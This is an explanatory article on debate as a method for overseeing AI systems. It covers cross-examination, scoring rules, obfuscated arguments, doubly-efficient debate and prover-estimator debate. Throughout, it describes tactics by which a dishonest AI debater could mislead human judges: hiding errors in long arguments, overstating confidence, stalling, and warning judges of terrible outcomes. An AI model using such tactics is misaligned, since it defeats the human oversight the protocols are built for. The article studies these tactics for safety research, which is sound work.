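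The team was also unsure what judges should conclude from an objection that nobody challenged. It told judges to assume they would probably have accepted the objection as valid after a debate, but was fairly sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance of success, even if it is probably false. The opponent may still concede the objection if challenging it would be riskier than carrying on. How judges should interpret concessions depends on how debaters make them, which in turn depends on how judges interpret them.

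### Why cross-examination adds theoretical power

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" answer in exponential time, so the evidence may be exponentially long. It includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

Suppose a map has 2²⁰⁰ countries, and a short computer program defines it by computing whether any given pair shares a border. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the map without giving neighbours the same colour. A complete colouring would prove her claim, but its roughly 10⁶⁰ entries would be far too many for anyone to read.

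In ordinary debate, Bob could ask Alice for the colour of one country and then of its neighbour, and she would name a different colour the second time. With cross-examination, he puts the two questions to separate copies of Alice, neither of which knows what he asked the other. If the copies all follow the same fixed colouring and the claim is false, two neighbours must have the same colour. Bob asks about those two, and the judge sees the clash. If the copies answer at random, he can ask several of them about one country and show that they disagree. If the claim is true, Alice uses a correct colouring and Bob can't find a clash.

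Barnes and colleagues explain the effect with the halving game from 2018, in which Alice states what a computer's memory holds midway through a run and Bob disputes one half of the run. The game fails when the memory is too large for the judge to read, because Alice can then describe it only loosely. Her description may fit both a state that follows from the start of the run and a different state that leads to the result she claims, and she can choose between them after Bob has picked a half.

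Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start, for any single bit of memory at any step. The copy has no information about which half he will dispute, so its answers commit Alice as firmly as writing out the whole run would. Bob can then trace the error to one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice changes one of those bits, he can quote the copy's conflicting answer.

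The result depends on strong assumptions. As in the 2018 proof, the debaters need unlimited computation, since Bob has to find two clashing neighbours among some 10⁶⁰ countries. He must also know how Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by having both debaters run on the same model and share its internal calculations. One reader objected that two copies could work on different things and so end up with different information. Another found the separate proof document hard to follow and asked for the theorem to be stated in standard terms.

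In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano warned in *Debate update* that the extra power disappears if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. The judge can then trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins. We can therefore infer little from the NEXP result about what a trained system could prove to a judge.

Hubinger used this kind of result to rank other safety proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes a person who can solve any problem in P and asks which problems an optimal model would answer correctly under that person's supervision. His updated list, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, puts debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate and above several methods that reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The ranking helps compare mechanisms, but it doesn't measure human ability.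 As one reader of the first post noted, people can solve small cases of very hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists cross-examination as an alternative protocol in its material on debate research. Some theorists now use the word for a different procedure. In the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how little of a transcript a judge must read, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong one. This procedure needs no saved copies because the first debater has already committed to everything in writing, which Barnes had found impossible for arguments in ordinary language. The newer results also assume debaters with unlimited computation.

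### Misleading truths and endless questions

The team kept changing the rules during 2020, and Barnes and Christiano list the later changes in *Debate update*. One concerns arguments whose claims are all true but whose conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a debater might argue that the water level in a glass rises because an air bubble makes an ice cube float higher and the ice above the surface turns into water in the glass. Both claims are true, but they don't show that the level rises. If the next round can only be about one of the claims, the honest debater has nothing false to dispute.

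The solution was a meta-debate, in which every argument includes an extra question about which answer is better given everything both sides have said in the round. The honest debater can make this question the topic of the next round and explain why the conclusion doesn't follow. The early 2020 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, and the meta-debate gave them a fixed place.

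Debaters originally argued about whether claims were true, but that isn't always clear. France has no king, for example, and people disagree about whether "the king of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. OpenAI then had each debater answer a question and asked the judge "which answer is better". This also lets a debater with incomplete knowledge give a cautious answer and argue that the opponent is too confident.

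But asking for the better answer invites arguments about the consequences of picking it. Barnes told Filan about an American student debate in which one team argued that its answer would make debating more fun and so benefit students. She doesn't want to ban such arguments outright, because people will also ask AI systems what they should do. A debater could misuse them by telling the judge that something terrible will happen if the other side wins. The researchers assumed that judges would follow their instructions, so the experiments offer no evidence about this kind of pressure.

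Choosing the next topic caused another problem. If a randomly picked debater chooses, a dishonest one can repeat the same question whenever it is picked, and the debate may never reach a point that the judge can settle. Barnes considered this as serious as losing debates, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless for training.

To prevent it, the team introduced recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, the system picks one of them at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

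Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and gains ten for winning. An honest debater who needs three choices to expose a mistake finishes seven points ahead. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep making choices but will never reach a mistake, so it only loses points. This penalty favours the debater who knows where the other has gone wrong. It doesn't help an honest debater who is sure there is a mistake but can't find it.

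### Scoring probabilities

An honest debater is often uncertain and should be able to say so, but only declaring a winner rewards exaggeration. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim turns out to be true and the dishonest debater's number looks better. A debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to overstate its confidence.

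Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. In their version, the difference between the two debaters' scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, so it reflects how strongly the outcome supports one debater's probabilities over the other's.

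- If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points.
- If the claim is false, the dishonest debater had given this outcome a probability of only 0.01%, compared with the honest debater's 2%. The change in score is ln(0.0001/0.02), a loss of about 5.3 points.

Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points from the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 from the two false ones, so it ends up about 8.6 points behind, although it would have won 98 of the 100 debates. Training must therefore maximise the average score instead of the number of wins.

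The scoring rule works mathematically, but it requires judges to recognise the rare false claims with more precision than most people have. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out long honest arguments for some of their physics questions, the two sides' probabilities for the final claims were close together, in some arguments no further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

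Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that claims A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater is confident that at least one is false but doesn't know which. If the debater gave each a 50% chance and the claims were treated as independent, the chance that both are true would be 25%. The team therefore had debaters answer each question assuming that the opponent's answers to its own earlier questions were correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

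### What the experiments measured

The reports give reasons for each rule and examples of its use, but no figures for how often judges reached the right verdict. Neither *Writeup* nor *Debate update* compares accuracy before and after a change or says whether any version met the 90% target. The claims that free text failed and that cross-examination helped in several practical examples rest on the researchers' own observations of debates they ran. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work.

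This was partly deliberate. The early debates had so many obvious problems that the team relied mostly on its own members instead of outside debaters and judges, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. Testing this way finds faults quickly, and a single debate can be enough to show that a dishonest tactic exists. These tests are much weaker evidence that a new rule has removed the tactic, because the people testing the rule had often designed it and may not have been very good at cheating.

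For later trials, the team improved its selection of judges. It wanted attentive readers who would still find the debate questions difficult, so candidates had to answer all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The team also added a person to explain what the question meant, to keep arguments about its wording out of the debate. This person did not see the debate or know the answer.

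In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to win dishonestly under the rules. She wanted people who understood the physics and were very good at deception to play against trained honest debaters, with judges who had five minutes for the final round. She planned to start with a small pilot, then bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. This would have been a much harder test than internal play, but *Debate update*, published four months later, gives no results from such a contest.

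Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team thought its rule changes had fixed several of the problems, including ambiguity and failure to focus on the right point. But the team had also found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, and recursion doesn't help against one because the honest debater doesn't know which claim to dispute.

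## The obfuscated arguments problem

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, a problem they had no fix for. Such an argument has many steps, and a few bad ones are enough to invalidate it. Both debaters know the right answer for other reasons, so they know the argument's conclusion is false. But neither knows which steps are bad, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

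Irving and others had anticipated a version of this problem years earlier, when they pointed out that playing debate well might take more computation than the debaters have. The stalling tactics that Kovařík and Carey described in 2019 are a milder problem, because the honest debater still has a rebuttal. Barnes and Christiano claim two new findings, that people debating in ordinary language can often create the problem and that the result is hard to distinguish from honest play.

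### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors, where the dishonest debater says it has none.

The honest debater can know that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 isn't prime, and the calculation never used its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests of this kind run quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the factors.

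The honest debater runs such a test and offers a two-step proof that it works: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. For the example to work, both claims should be about the smaller of the two factors. Otherwise one claim is plainly false wherever X lies, because one factor is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it.

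The honest debater now has to dispute one of the claims but doesn't know which. If the debater could always tell which half contained the factor, about 1,000 successive choices would be enough to find it. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its two steps must be wrong but it is too hard to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater can point out that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there isn't one, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. The judge could probably also check every step of this proof. The problem is serious only when the honest argument is also long and hard to check, as some proofs are. Mathematicians have believed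 some incorrect proofs for years.

### One bad step in a thousand

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one step at random finds the error one time in 1,000. An honest argument of the same length passes the check every time. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, passing the check raises the chance that it is honest from 50% to about 50.03%. To have a 90% chance of catching the error, the judge would need to check 900 steps.

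The judge can't learn much from what the debaters say either, because in both cases one debater says errors are unlikely enough to trust the argument and the other says there is probably an error somewhere.

Recursion was supposed to make checking every step unnecessary, but it does so only if a debater knows where the error is. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. A debater who knows where the error is will choose the correct half each time and win, while one who has to guess will choose correctly every time with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, which is no better than picking a step at random.

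Random checks work much better when an argument's conclusion can hold despite a few errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, checking one random step of a failed argument finds an error at least 10% of the time, and checking 22 finds one about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted when the argument is small enough to search at random, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified with either kind of argument.

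An honest debater who can't find the error in a dishonest argument might still win by convincing the judge that nobody could be expected to find it. This requires a relevant difference between the honest and dishonest arguments that the debater knows about and can explain to a layperson.

### What debaters with limited computation can prove

The theorems for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computation, which the researchers never expected to build. They hoped that AI systems could think compactly about problems that are enormous when written out for people, and that debate would let the systems unpack only the disputed parts. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic, because the guarantee shrinks to MA when debaters are limited to polynomial time.

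MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie, and he sends Arthur one written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins, for example to choose which parts to test. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if two conditions hold.

- When the answer is "yes", some proof exists that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- When the answer is "no", Arthur rejects every proof with probability at least 2/3.

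Arthur can make his error rate as low as he likes by repeating the check and taking the majority result. The proof must be short enough for Arthur to read, whereas the 2018 debate game was supposed to settle exponentially long arguments.

A reader asked why the debaters couldn't write out their full arguments at the start and then quote passages from each other's. If a quoted passage had no support, the opponent would have to provide some. The researchers replied that this does work and is close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But debaters with polynomial time can only write out arguments of polynomial length, which limits this format to problems in MA instead of PSPACE.

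In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* described the same loss in a debate with two levels. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't follow, and each step can be broken into 1,000 smaller ones that people can judge. The full argument at that level has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one he thinks is wrong, and she unpacks only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. If neither knows which step is wrong, Bob has to ask her to unpack all of them, and the debate is back to a million steps.

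A debater can be sure of an answer and still be unable to find the mistake in an argument against it. Barnes and Christiano attribute this to how experts know things. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that makes a layperson equally confident. The expert uses concepts that the layperson lacks, and trusts them partly from experience. An argument in the layperson's terms can divide the problem in ways that make those concepts useless for finding the error.

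### The physics arguments

The team found that it could build such arguments for all the physics questions it had been studying. Barnes and Christiano published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions in which each answer depends on the answers to smaller questions. They saw no easy way to find the error without going through every question in the tree. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained it.

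They also looked for signs that would reveal a dishonest tree, but honest arguments can show the same two possible signs. The first is that the argument doesn't match how the debater reached the belief. An honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts that a layperson wouldn't accept, and has to construct a different argument for the debate. The second is that the argument is long and fails if any one of many steps is wrong. Two honest trees had about 30 questions each when the team had worked out less than half of each tree.

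At the ends of these honest trees, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. If an argument has 60 independent steps that must all be right, and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion. The honest tree for a puzzle about three icebergs had a weak point where the honest debater would probably have lost. To fix it, the debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part of the argument to cover gravity and the buoyancy of the ice in both water and air.

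This is weak evidence for how common the problem is. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can reliably make obfuscated arguments. The team had written several such arguments and judged informally that a practised debater could learn to make them well. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the researchers said that nobody had tested this systematically. Other experts might easily find errors that the people who wrote the arguments could not.

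Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and took this as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to use it. This inference relies heavily on a few examples, since Barnes and Christiano gave no figures for how often debaters tried obfuscation or won with it. But the researchers thought that people might not be naturally good at it, and a model trained on many thousands of debates could be better.

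### Whether the rules are to blame

The team discovered the problem after adding strict rules, but Barnes and Christiano think the rules didn't cause it, because they also saw the tactic in debates without them. One was a free-text debate in which one side explained and the other asked questions, and two were completely free exchanges. It was harder to tell how much the tactic helped in these debates, because a dishonest debater could already get away with evasion and didn't need an argument with a hidden error. The rules removed most of the easier ways to cheat, which made the tactic more noticeable.

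A related method called iterated amplification, which involves no debate, has the same problem. A model answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving those to copies of itself and combining their answers. The next model learns to imitate the whole process. If the split includes questions that the model can't answer, the final answer may be wrong. The researchers said that you can't always distinguish such a split from a good one without unpacking the entire tree of questions. Both methods split a problem into parts, and that seems a more likely cause than any rule about who speaks when.

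The format still affects how an honest debater can respond to an obfuscated argument. In free text, the debater can spend every turn arguing that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious, and the judge may agree. In a recursive debate, the topic narrows to one small claim, and if that claim is true, the dishonest side wins. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, because in earlier protocols a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses.

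### Proposed replies

One reader thought the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could win that debate. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gives the example of two debaters who disagree about how to solve a mechanics problem. One says that thinking about energy usually gives the right answer and that adding up the forces tends to go wrong. This debater believes so from experience with many problems and has no logical argument for it. The opponent claims to have had the opposite experience.

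Debate can handle such a claim in principle. The first debater says how well the energy method worked on each half of the problems it has seen, and the opponent disputes one of the figures. But a trained model won't have a record of how a method did on each example, so neither side can tell which figure is wrong. The debate about whether the argument is obfuscated then has the same problem as the original debate.

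Barnes concluded that no change to the rules would fix this and that debate needed help from another method. Christiano proposed imitative generalisation, which tries to put what a model has learned from data into a form that people can examine. In Barnes's example, if every husky in the training set stands in snow, a model may learn to label any snowy picture "husky". In imitative generalisation, the computer instead searches for written instructions that people find plausible in advance and that let them label the training pictures correctly. People would reject "a husky is a picture with snow in it", although it fits the data. For a large model, the instructions would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would use debate to assess them piece by piece. Barnes said that the researchers had no version they expected to work in practice.

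Rohin Shah was less worried. In January 2021, he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* that he wasn't sure the problem would matter in practice, and that the techniques people use to make AI systems robust might also deal with it. He didn't say which techniques, and he described himself as very confused about the question.

Another approach is to catch the dishonest debater claiming knowledge it doesn't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this to the factoring example. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and gives the result to a fresh copy of Alice. If she says there is no factor in a range where Bob knows there is one, he has shown she can't really answer such questions. This requires Bob to make test questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from real ones.

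For some problems, Bob can't make such questions. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into an output that nobody can work backwards from. Bob can ask which input gives a certain output and know the answer if he chose the input first and computed the output from it. But if the output is fixed in advance, he has to search for a matching input like everyone else. A reader also pointed out that Alice could answer every test question with "I don't know". The researchers replied that this would count against her only if the test questions were about as hard as the real ones, and they didn't know how to define that usefully.

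The remaining option is to restrict which arguments debaters may use. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, but they don't say what it would be. A ban on arguments that resemble the factoring example would be easy to write but would miss the physics arguments. A ban on long arguments that depend on every step would also exclude Barnes and Christiano's own honest trees.

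One reader of the 2024 post was more hopeful because an obfuscated argument has to spread its possible errors thinly over many steps. That is easy with prime factors but may be difficult for most other subjects, and people may be able to recognise the exceptions. The researchers replied that weaker forms are probably common, such as when the task is to find the best of something and more searching might turn up a better option. In most of those cases, Bob can win by searching longer than Alice did. Factoring is harder because a partial search usually doesn't help locate the factor.

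In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still listed the problem as an open area of research. Later protocols reject arguments whose conclusions depend too delicately on their parts.

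## Doubly-efficient debate: guarantees for debaters with limited computation

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation. When their computation is limited, debate can fail because of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by having both sides agree on a step-by-step procedure beforehand, then debate whether one debater has carried it out correctly.

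The paper, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2024, uses contract drafting as its motivating case. A misplaced comma in a legal text can cost millions, so an expert would have to read every passage of a long draft to grade one training example. The goal is for the expert to read only a few sentences to grade it, however long the draft is.

### What each side may spend

"Doubly efficient" means efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. Let T be the number of steps needed to carry out the procedure once, trusting every step. The honest debater must be able to win with little more than T steps of computation. The judge must do far less computation and ask people only a few questions, ideally a number that doesn't grow with T.

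The dishonest debater has unlimited computation. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among four demands that earlier theory didn't meet. The other three are noisy human judgement, a precise count of human answers, and an honest strategy that a real system could run. In 2018, researchers hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Doubly-efficient debate requires a protocol to provably satisfy this condition.

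### Disputing a single step

Suppose someone wants to know whether a 5,000-clause office lease lets the landlord enter without notice. The agreed procedure is to ask whether each clause allows this, and to answer "no" if every reply is "no".

1. Debater A carries out the procedure in the open. It writes down the result of every step, including the reply it expects a person to give about each clause.
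2. Debater B either accepts the transcript or points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. If the step is right, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

If A has followed the procedure, the transcript contains no wrong step for B to point out. If A's final answer is wrong, the transcript must contain a wrong step, and B can find one by carrying out the procedure itself and comparing results. Unlimited computation doesn't help a dishonest A, because a wrong answer still requires a wrong step. Obfuscated arguments work because they contain errors that the other debater can't recognise, and B never faces such an error here.

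The theorem for this protocol covers deterministic procedures, in which people always give the same reply to the same question. Under the theorem, the honest debater always wins and runs in O(T log T) time, meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T when T is large. The log T factor comes from keeping track of the current position in the transcript.

The protocol needs a judge who can skip most of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination to include this ability, as well as the ability to question separate copies of a debater. They note that a separate copy of a language model can be the same model with the earlier messages removed from its input.

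If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, A can't write out the whole run. The debaters can instead play the halving game from 2018, in which A states what the computer's memory holds midway and B picks the half it disputes. B reruns T steps in the first round and half as many in each later round, for a total of less than 2T. For a run of a million steps with 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 snapshots, or 200,000 bits, and still asks a person at most one question.

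In the table, S is the size of the memory and ℓ is the length of one question to a person. K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small errors in predicted human answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving game | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, one disputed step | O(T log T) | O(ℓ log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, noisy human answers | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + ℓ log T) | O(K²) |

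People answer questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but without human feedback, and users trust A's answer as long as B doesn't object. Irving and colleagues had expected that people could skip the debate after training. Keeping B requires more computation for every answer, but it provides a check in cases that training didn't cover.

### When people disagree

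People don't all answer a question the same way, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider a random oracle, which answers "yes" to each question with some probability. The procedure's result is then random too. The correct answer is "yes" if the procedure outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it outputs "yes" less than one third of the time.

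This could bring back the 2018 problem of invented coin tosses, in which no single step is wrong. In the new protocol, A no longer chooses the outcome of a random step.

1. A states the probability that the next result is "yes".
2. A copy of A and a copy of B each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and neither sees the other's choice. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part.
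3. If the sum is no larger than A's stated probability, the result is "yes".
4. B may stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares the share of "yes" replies with A's figure.
5. If B never stops the debate, the last result is the verdict.

As long as one of the two copies picks at random, the sum is also random, so neither side can control it. A can at most misstate a probability, and B can challenge that.

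Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for combining the existing studies:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks.
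3. Combine the remaining studies with a standard statistical model.
4. Measure what accounts for the differences between them.

A carries out this plan and lists its grounds for each decision, such as the passages that justify including a study. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so A has to predict what people would say. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.75 that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the two copies pick 0.62 and 0.55, the sum is 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17. That is below 0.75, so A records a flaw and leaves the study out. A would include the same study in a quarter of runs.

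If B thinks 3/4 is wrong, it stops the debate. Human raters then answer the question about this one study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. Nobody has to read the other studies or check the statistics.

If the researcher doesn't start with a plan, A proposes one and justifies it step by step. The agreed procedure is then to check that each part of the justification is clearly correct before carrying out the plan. The theorems still hold, but the time limits cover only the work A does after finding a plan.

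### How small errors add up

B can't object to tiny errors, because neither it nor the judge can measure a probability exactly. If A is dishonest, it could therefore shift every probability slightly in its favour. Over thousands of steps, these errors might reverse the result, even if none is large enough to lose A a challenge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which is a smoothness condition. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the procedure's final answer is "yes" must change by less than K × δ. Every procedure satisfies the condition for some K, but K can be as large as the number of steps.

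Consider some procedures that draw on 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

- One picks a single question at random and reports the reply. Its K is about 1.
- Another says "yes" only if all 1,000 replies are "yes". If people always say "yes", so does the procedure. If each reply is "yes" only 99.9% of the time, the procedure says "yes" just 37% of the time. Its K is about 1,000.
- A third takes a majority vote. If 90% of people would say "yes" to each question, K is a little over 2. If people are almost evenly split, K is about 25.

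In the theorem for noisy answers, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whichever side it defends. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority would make the verdict about 99% reliable. The honest debater runs in O(K²T log T) time, and the judge needs O(K²) human answers.

Checking every step directly would take up to T human answers, so debate saves effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. K² is a million for the procedure that needs 1,000 positive replies, which is far too large. For the almost evenly split vote, K² is roughly 600 for 1,000 questions, which is only just small enough. In the best case, K stays fixed as the task grows, so the number of human answers does too.

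The number of answers the judge must collect is fixed, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the written protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the share of "yes" replies must match A's figure to within 1/600. In the caffeine example, the share would have to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. A panel of 100 people would typically miss the true share by about four percentage points by chance.

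Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen these constants to make the proof work rather than to keep the number of answers low, and a looser tolerance would reduce that number greatly. But measuring a probability ten times as precisely takes about 100 times as many answers, so a practical version with a few raters would have weaker guarantees than the theorem.

The team also formalised the theorem for noisy answers in Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. They did this mainly to learn Lean. The formal version takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of the debaters' copies. Its constants also differ from the printed ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the formal version's. The check makes a logical error in the formalised argument very unlikely, but it does not test whether people behave like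 the oracle in the theorem.

### The price of writing everything out

The guarantee covers only whether A followed the procedure, so the procedure itself has to be good. Suppose clause 12 of the lease defines "emergency" to include routine inspections, and clause 3,112 lets the landlord enter without notice in an emergency. Each clause is harmless alone, but together they let the landlord inspect without notice. If the procedure is to check each clause separately, A can follow it without error and still reach the wrong answer, and B has no step to dispute.

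A better procedure would also ask about every pair of clauses, about 12.5 million questions in all. Asking about every set of three would take about 21 billion. The judge would still look at only one step, but both debaters would have to work through every step.

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice compared with recursive debate. In their example of the AI system that submits a large change to a codebase, doubly-efficient debate would require the system to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would only have to explain the parts that the reviewer disputes.

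The computation required grows quickly with the depth of the argument. Li and colleagues note that if each claim splits into q subclaims and the splitting goes d levels deep, exploring the whole tree takes about qᵈ steps. Ten subclaims at each of six levels produce a million claims at the bottom, and in doubly-efficient debate both debaters have to work through all of them.

For many tasks, there may be no procedure that is practical to run. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* responds to the objection that some AI computations don't break down into steps people can judge. It argues that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and that, under a widely held hypothesis, one kind of computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make the human version impractically long. If the human version takes the cube of the AI's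 steps, an answer that took the AI 10,000 steps would take a trillion.

This reply also seems too generous. People could check every multiplication inside a neural network, but that would only show that the network produced a certain answer, not that the answer is right. A model may rely on a rule of thumb it picked up from its training data, and a justification that people can check might be as long as the data. The 2023 paper acknowledges that powerful systems may do computations that have no human-checkable transcript of feasible length.

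Randomness in the oracle represents disagreement between people, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If three quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound study, A wins by predicting that proportion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions, and what happens when the debaters predict human answers less accurately than the theorems assume.

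### How much the judge has to read

The 2023 theorems are about the number of questions put to people. In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count every bit the judge reads, whether from the debaters' transcript or from the original question. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict.

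The basic method again has one debater write out the whole computation. Suppose a circuit of about a million gates can solve the problem, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge then reads 23 bits: 20 for the gate's number and three for the values Alice gave for its output and two inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one more bit.

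The paper compares this with a method that works like the quantifier game from 2018. The debaters start at the last gate and take turns pointing to an input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge has to read every choice, so if the million gates form 1,000 layers, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits instead of 23. Listing every gate saves the judge this reading but requires Alice to write far more.

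Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this method to the judge so that it covers everything debate can efficiently decide. In any such debate, a circuit of manageable size can compute the judge's verdict from the transcript. Alice writes out this computation as well, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only the gate Bob points to.

No protocol can do much better when the answer might depend on any bit of the question. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach only about a million different positions. If the question is a million bits long, a judge who reads fewer than 20 can't reach some positions, and the answer may depend on one of them. Letting the judge choose positions at random would save at most about three bits.

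If every bit of a million-bit question matters, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 is also enough, however complex the problem is, but the number their method requires depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that size grows with the square of the question's length, the judge reads about 43 bits. This is still a tiny share of the question, and it would be hard to prove that an ordinary problem needs even six bits more than the minimum. Such a proof would show that the problem's circuits must have at least 8n gates for questions of n bits, while the best result so far for any explicit problem is about 5n.

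The method requires both debaters to know the judge's reasoning as a circuit, gate by gate. Nobody has such a circuit for a person, and debaters can't make practical use of the one inside a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also ask how the count would change if the judge could consult human opinion, and they don't know whether the logarithmic count still holds when the debaters' computation is limited, as it is in the 2023 theorems.

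## Prover-estimator debate: one side decomposes, the other estimates

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments, but it demands a lot of the debaters, who have to work through the whole argument in advance. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which goes back to recursion and expands only one branch of the argument. To deal with obfuscation, they gave the second debater, Bob, the easier job of estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than saying which one is false.

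### The rules

Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". Each round then has four steps.

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims, with a fixed rule for how their answers settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers, such as "the first subclaim is true and the other two are false". Together, these also give a probability for each subclaim alone.
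4. Alice picks one subclaim as the topic of the next round.

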